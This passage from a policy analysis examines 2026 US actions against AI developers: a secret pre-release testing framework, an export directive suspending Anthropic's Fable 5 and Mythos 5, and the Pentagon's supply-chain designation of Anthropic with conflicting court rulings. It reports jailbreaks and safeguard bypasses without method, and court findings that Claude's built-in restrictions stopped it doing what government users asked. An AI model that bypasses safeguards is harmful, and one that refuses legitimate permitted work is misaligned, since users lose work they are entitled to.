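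The next day officials went through the framework with industry staff, including some from Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation and allied governments still did not know what it contained. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish it. The White House had still not done so on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

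By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now "choosing which companies can release their products". The order does not give the executive branch that power. The framework might create pressure that the order does not mention, but outsiders can't check this without reading the framework.

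On 30 October the government refused to release any records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index, which describes 30 records totalling 60 pages. The government withheld the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, partly on national security grounds. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, though the official may have been speaking loosely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and the framework still appears to be secret in early December.

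The index lists 28 messages to AI developers that name partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so the government was running some version of the scheme more than a month before it finished the framework. It kept the rules secret and used at least the part about trusted partners, whereas an administration that only wanted to look concerned about AI would more likely have published its rules and then done little with them.

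The government says it derived the partner names from confidential customer lists, which is a plausible reason to withhold the 28 messages. It is a weaker reason to withhold seven pages of general rules that a newcomer would need to read before deciding whether to take part. The government may be withholding those pages because they could show an attacker what the tests look for, or because they could show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for and received. The administration has willingly publicised other voluntary arrangements. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one of them, an accord on AI safety practices that six companies signed on 29 September.

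### What the callers won

The timing is the best evidence that the phone calls made Trump much more likely to cancel the signing when he did. He had let preparations continue until guests were travelling, then cancelled within hours of speaking to three people who were critics of the order or close to the industry. The evidence is strongest for Sacks, whom a White House official blamed directly. It is weaker for Zuckerberg and for Musk, who denies responsibility, because nobody has published what either of them said to the president.

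The callers had much less influence on the final policy. They obtained a delay of twelve days and perhaps the shorter window, though other companies had already been asking for a shorter window. Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary system would become mandatory, and the signed text does no more to prevent this than the draft did. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". Outside observers still disagree about where the scheme will lead. The law firm Skadden thinks it could provide a foundation for more substantial oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026), but Senator Bernie Sanders told Lennett's readers that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

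The government's intentions are harder to identify because officials wanted different things. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who took the risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign. Staff at the National Economic Council were reportedly receptive to the lobbying against the order. Outside the administration, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked for *mandatory* testing days before. Allison's picture of several players sharing one side of a chessboard describes this better than any single motive does, because the cancellation and the signing served different groups.

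Officials who wanted the order kept pushing for it after the cancellation. The records that the government withheld in October include a draft dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, containing a discussion with Justice Department lawyers about legal authority. Two officials later said senior aides persuaded Trump he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

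Trump's view is the hardest to determine. He probably would not have signed almost the same text twelve days later if he objected to any government role in reviewing models. If he objected only to the 90 days, he could have had the number changed without cancelling the ceremony so publicly. A week before he signed, Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that American AI policy depended on the last person the president had talked to. His two decisions fit that description well, but he may also have disliked the order throughout and signed it because his aides convinced him that another model like Mythos was coming.

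## The export directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order of 2 June left developers free to refuse government testing. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June. The directive was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

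### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

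Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. At least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

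Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and, according to GeekWire, planned to invest up to $20 billion more. A warning is usually believable when the sender expects it to damage their own investment, but Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy foresaw export controls. Amazon also may not have volunteered the warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

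The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had tried for hours, starting early that day, to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied to Fox Business that the company had ever refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

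These accounts may describe the same conversations. Amodei argued on the phone that the flaw was narrow, and Politico reported that he resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials who thought the flaw was serious could easily have taken that as a refusal. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

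### How an is-informed letter works

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a tool of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The procedure is short:

1. BIS concludes that a company's exports carry an unacceptable risk of reaching a prohibited use or user, such as a foreign military intelligence agency.
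2. It informs the company in writing that those exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule.
3. The company stops the exports or applies for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send the letter.
4. If the company exports without a licence, it risks criminal and civil penalties.

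Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule. A typical letter concerns one exporter's dealings with particular buyers, so publishing it could warn those buyers. That reason for secrecy hardly applied here, because the letter covered every foreign national and Anthropic had to explain to its customers why the models were gone. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

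The letter applied to Anthropic's own staff because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a "foreign person" in its California office has legally exported it to the country that person comes from. Foreign persons include engineers on work visas, but not citizens or lawful permanent residents. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

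One of the two powers Lutnick cited lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other power concerns military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

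Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. BIS had said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought the law did not yet cover it.

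Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests Commerce might argue that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own models on the answers. But people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. Rozenshtein found the directive's legal basis at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan the directive was "on very shaky legal ground".

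### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026)). Anthropic's foreign employees and more than 100 American institutions regained access. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards.

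Four days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic recorded in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say what would count as a breach, and the letter gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

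Anthropic described its side of the deal in more detail. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It said it would give the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, lend staff to the testers, and set aside computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government.

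### The case for a security response

Officials had reasons to worry about these models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 runs on the same model, a serious failure of its safeguards could have given anyone those abilities. Officials had also begun to distrust the company's judgement about who should have access. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe, the government approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company's access when the government asked.

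The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. The dispute about partners also explains the letter's scope better than the flaw does. A flaw in Fable 5 would be just as dangerous if an American criminal exploited it, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around. A worry about foreign access would explain why the letter covered both models but only foreign users.

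Fox Business reported that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw. But a week after the letter, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026)). Anthropic had complied by then, and he may have been praising it for that.

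The technical evidence for the shutdown is weak. When Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report, every other model it tested matched Fable 5's most serious result, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had supposedly failed, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

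Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the flaw. Semafor could not find out what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with the company. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter, which fits a security motive, but a government that mainly wanted concessions would also have lifted them once it got some.

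### The case for pressure on Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Lutnick's letter restricted only Anthropic, and the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter named a type of risk but that Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day" proved he was right to throw the company out of the Pentagon.

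Hegseth's post shows that he welcomed the controls, but not that he asked for them. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute and said the administration had acted "reluctantly". Sacks had been attacking Anthropic for months, so his denial is weak evidence on its own. But some of the government's conduct is hard to explain as a campaign against the company. Officials had approved most of the foreign partners for Mythos. They also ended the controls after 18 days, when Anthropic was preparing to go public and a longer ban would have hurt it much more.

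On the night of the shutdown, Albergotti (2026) proposed in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the directive could be judged as policy or retribution by whether other AI companies faced the same restrictions. The obvious comparison at the time was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier Mythos Preview (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)). The institute also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request in the test (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable 5. Yet the US government is not known to have restricted GPT-5.5, and Digital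 Today relayed a report that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies.

An official told Axios that other models fell below the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. The claim about other models could be true, since Mythos 5 was newer than the model in the British comparison, but the government has not published the bar. The government soon made a similar request of OpenAI. On 26 June the company said that, because of this request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

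GPT-5.6 reached the general public in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rates all three versions "High" for hacking ability. *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) reports secondhand that the British institute had found universal jailbreaks in this model too.

OpenAI's delay is evidence that the directive was not simply the result of a grudge against Anthropic, because the administration also slowed down a company it was not fighting. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own. And if the British findings are right, the administration allowed the general release of a model with a broader weakness than the one that led it to stop Fable 5. No similar letter to another AI developer seems to have become public since, though that is weak evidence because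 these letters are normally secret.

### Officials without a testing law

On 12 June the government had no working procedure for a case like this. Trump's order had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, and only ten had passed. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5's release was the order's first test case. The test went badly, and the order gave officials no power to intervene.

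The government relied on export law, whose limits explain several odd features of the letter. Commerce can control what reaches foreigners but has no general power to take a product away from Americans, so it restricted foreign nationals and left Anthropic to work out how to exclude them. The military intelligence clause was probably useful because it allowed Commerce to act immediately by letter, even though it was poorly suited to a worldwide ban. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes officials as stretching rules about the movement of goods and information to cover a service that stays on American servers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile".

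Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review and said the law did not require one. Lutnick sent the letter about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time for a new evaluation. If officials relied on tests from before the release, they would need to explain why they had not objected then.

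Improvisation better explains how the government acted than why it acted against Anthropic. Some officials seem to have had a real security concern, and they used the only quick legal tool they had. Their distrust of Anthropic probably made them more willing to use it, but nothing published shows that their purpose was to punish the company.

Whatever officials intended in June, the directive brought the voluntary scheme closer to being mandatory. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers now knew BIS could restrict their models by other means if they ignored the path in Trump's order. Sacks had reportedly opposed that order in May because a voluntary system might become mandatory, but a month later he publicly defended the directive.

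### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied and did not sue, but it disputed the decision the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that a standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter, provided that outside assessors found the risks unacceptable and the law protected companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". This position goes further than OpenAI's June blueprint, under which CAISI could not block a release. It is also a change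 from 2024, when Anthropic opposed letting California act against a weak safety plan before any harm had occurred.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, would give the commerce secretary roughly this kind of power. What a developer says about the bill's wording is therefore better evidence of the developer's intentions than general support for such a power.

### What would settle the question

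On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), the members asked for most of the missing evidence, including the facts behind the claim about military intelligence, the technical tests, the results of the same tests on other companies' models, and the time at which anyone first raised a concern with Anthropic. No public reply seems to have appeared.

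CAISI's evaluation would be the most useful of these documents if it were dated. If the centre found before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that the flaw gave users abilities they could not get from other models, the security explanation would be much stronger. If the evaluation came afterwards, officials acted before looking for evidence to support their decision. A comparison with GPT-5.5 by the same method would show whether the government was applying a general standard or singling out Anthropic. Amazon's report would let independent experts judge the flaw without relying on Anthropic's description of it.

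If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, the evidence would more likely be in the messages they sent each other on 11 and 12 June. A court might have obtained some of them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to overturn.

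## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In June, Hegseth wrote that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, referring to the outcome of a contract dispute from the previous winter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on two uses. Hegseth then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the government had to file emails and internal memos, so outsiders know far more about this decision than about the export directive. Even with this evidence, the two courts disagreed about why Hegseth made the decision.

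### Two limits on Claude

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history, most of which both sides accept, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person making the decision.

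During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

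Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon denied wanting mass surveillance or weapons that act without human involvement. Officials could sincerely want neither and still object to a supplier having any say. Anthropic had a reason not to rely on the word "lawful", because a promise to obey the law would not stop the department from loosening its own policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this policy is an internal directive, which the department can change as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days.

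Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law behind Biden's 2023 reporting rule, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

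### The measures and the two statutes

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

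The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers agencies' information technology more broadly, and the risk of sabotage or manipulation can come from "any person". Both statutes require the secretary to determine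 that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under section 4713. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco. In the San Francisco case it also challenged Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### How American courts infer motive

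Two of the main tests come from Supreme Court decisions issued on the same day in January 1977. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for affordable housing, and the question was whether officials had meant to discriminate by race. The court listed the kinds of evidence that a judge should consider:

- whether the decision affects one group more heavily than others;
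- the historical background;
- the sequence of events just before the decision;
- departures from normal procedure, or from the considerations that usually settle such decisions;
- what officials said at the time, including in minutes and reports.

A judge weighs the factors together rather than calculating a score, and in that case the court found too little evidence of a discriminatory purpose.

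*Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* concerned mixed motives. An Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher who had contacted a radio station about a dress code and had also made obscene gestures at students. The court held that a person claiming retaliation must first show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The government can still win, even if the official resented the speech, by showing that it would have made the same decision without it.

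In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent a decision back to the Commerce Department because the stated reason for it did not match the evidence. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The agency's records showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Officials may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one, but a court can reject a contrived explanation without deciding what the real motive was.

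Two other doctrines favour the government. Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Judges also defer to the executive on national security, because officials know more about threats and a judge's mistake could lead to deaths. In terms of the earlier calculation, both doctrines raise the prior odds on the official explanation, so a challenger needs stronger evidence.

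### Judge Lin finds retaliation

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked all the measures. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to an analysis by the law firm Fluet published on Chambers' site (Chambers, 2026). The government then had to certify the full record behind its decisions. On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Her best evidence was Michael's memo. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen from "potentially manageable" to an "unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Courts usually have to infer that officials resented criticism, but Michael cited the criticism in his justification.

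Lin also relied on the kinds of evidence that *Arlington Heights* describes. She found no record of supply-chain concerns about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote this one. Nothing in the record described the less intrusive measures that Hegseth was supposed to have considered.

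The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael declared in court papers that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the shutdown claim and discussed the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude, while conceding that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

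Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them as it would hardware (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). That is a good reason to care about trust, but it applies to every AI company the Pentagon buys from. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained its refusal.

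Lin then applied the second step of the *Mt. Healthy* test, as later cases state it. The government argued that Anthropic would have seemed just as risky if it had refused the terms without speaking publicly. She answered that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the company and gave it clearances, and that Hegseth threatened a designation only after the dispute reached the press.

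This is the weakest part of her reasoning on motive. The demand to remove the long-standing limits was new, so two years without conflict do not show how Hegseth would have reacted to a private refusal. He also tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Amodei had by then published an essay and given a newspaper interview about the same limits, so Hegseth was not reacting only to a private negotiation.

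Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 either, because a supplier that argues openly about a contract is not an adversary planning covert sabotage. She held that the government should have warned the company before acting, and that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext like the one the Supreme Court rejected in the census case. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

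### The D.C. Circuit finds a real risk

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

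On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority therefore thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would interfere with Claude's design. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a passage in which Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

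The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI. It saw no violation of due process, because the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons and then given it a fair chance to respond.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, indicates that her disagreement concerned the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing. Katsas and Rao are both Trump appointees, which gives some observers a reason to suspect politics but does not show that the judges' arguments are wrong.

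The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the strongest argument for the majority's view, which is that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. A commander whose software refuses an order in the middle of a battle has the same problem whatever the supplier intended. But many suppliers have some such power, and section 4713 still refers to sabotage and manipulation.

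On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

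The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction. The appeals court for California put that appeal on hold, at both sides' request, to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

### Why the rulings differ

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
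| Evidence of a supply-chain risk | Too little to meet the definition | "Ample support" |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Much of the disagreement about risk comes from the wording of the two statutes. One covers risk from an adversary, while the other covers risk from a person. It is hard to argue that stubborn bargaining makes a company with a Top Secret clearance an adversary, but the company clearly counts as a person. A court could therefore strike down one designation and uphold the other without contradicting itself.

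The scope of the measures before each court also mattered. Lin could ask why a worry about military software would require the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, or a defence contractor to drop it from unrelated work. When a measure goes further than its stated reason requires, as with Stigler's truck limits, that is good evidence of another reason. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems and contracts, which fits that worry much better.

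The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. One of the refusals in the record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem and that nobody had suspected malice. In the disagreement over a military operation, an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use while talking to another supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin treated the executive's question as one comment that led to nothing, while the D.C. Circuit majority treated what was apparently the same episode as a reason for doubt about Claude in wartime.

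The courts considered different speech when assessing the retaliation claim. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the refused contract term with Anthropic's general support for AI regulation, which the Pentagon had tolerated for years. Lin considered the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which was much closer to the decision in time and subject. She also required the government to prove that it would have acted without that criticism, while the D.C. Circuit looked for, and found, support for the Pentagon's judgement.

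These differences do not fully explain why the rulings conflict. Both courts considered whether Hegseth had retaliated in determinations he signed on the same day, and they reached different conclusions.

### A third explanation

Lin's judgment establishes that criticism was a substantial part of the motive, at least in the reasons that officials wrote down, and that the government failed to prove it would have acted without it. Some people in the Pentagon may still have worried about Claude. The D.C. Circuit's finding of "ample support" shows that a reasonable official could have acted out of concern for security, but not that Hegseth did.

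A third explanation, which neither court had to weigh against retaliation, is that Hegseth was using the designation to win a contract. Several facts fit this better than they fit a fear of sabotage. Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a security threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Signing would have ended the dispute about permitted uses, but it would not have stopped a saboteur from poisoning the next model.

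Some of the other contradictions are weaker evidence than critics think. A department can depend on a product and distrust its supplier, and dependence makes the distrust more worrying. The threat to use the Defense Production Act could therefore be consistent with a fear of Anthropic, although Lin saw the two as inconsistent because that law would have treated the company as essential. The six-month transition could reflect the time it takes to replace software.

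The contract explanation does not account for everything either. Trump banned Claude from every federal agency more than an hour before the deadline. A government that wanted only a signature had little reason to carry out its threat while Anthropic could still sign, unless it hoped the ban would make the company give in or make other suppliers more compliant. Michael's complaints about the press and the insults from Trump and Hegseth are consistent with a wish to punish the company. Lin thought officials were pursuing a deal and a public punishment at the same time. Michael may have wanted the contract while Hegseth and Trump wanted to make an example of Anthropic, in which case the government had no single motive for the courts to find.

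### What Anthropic's refusal cost

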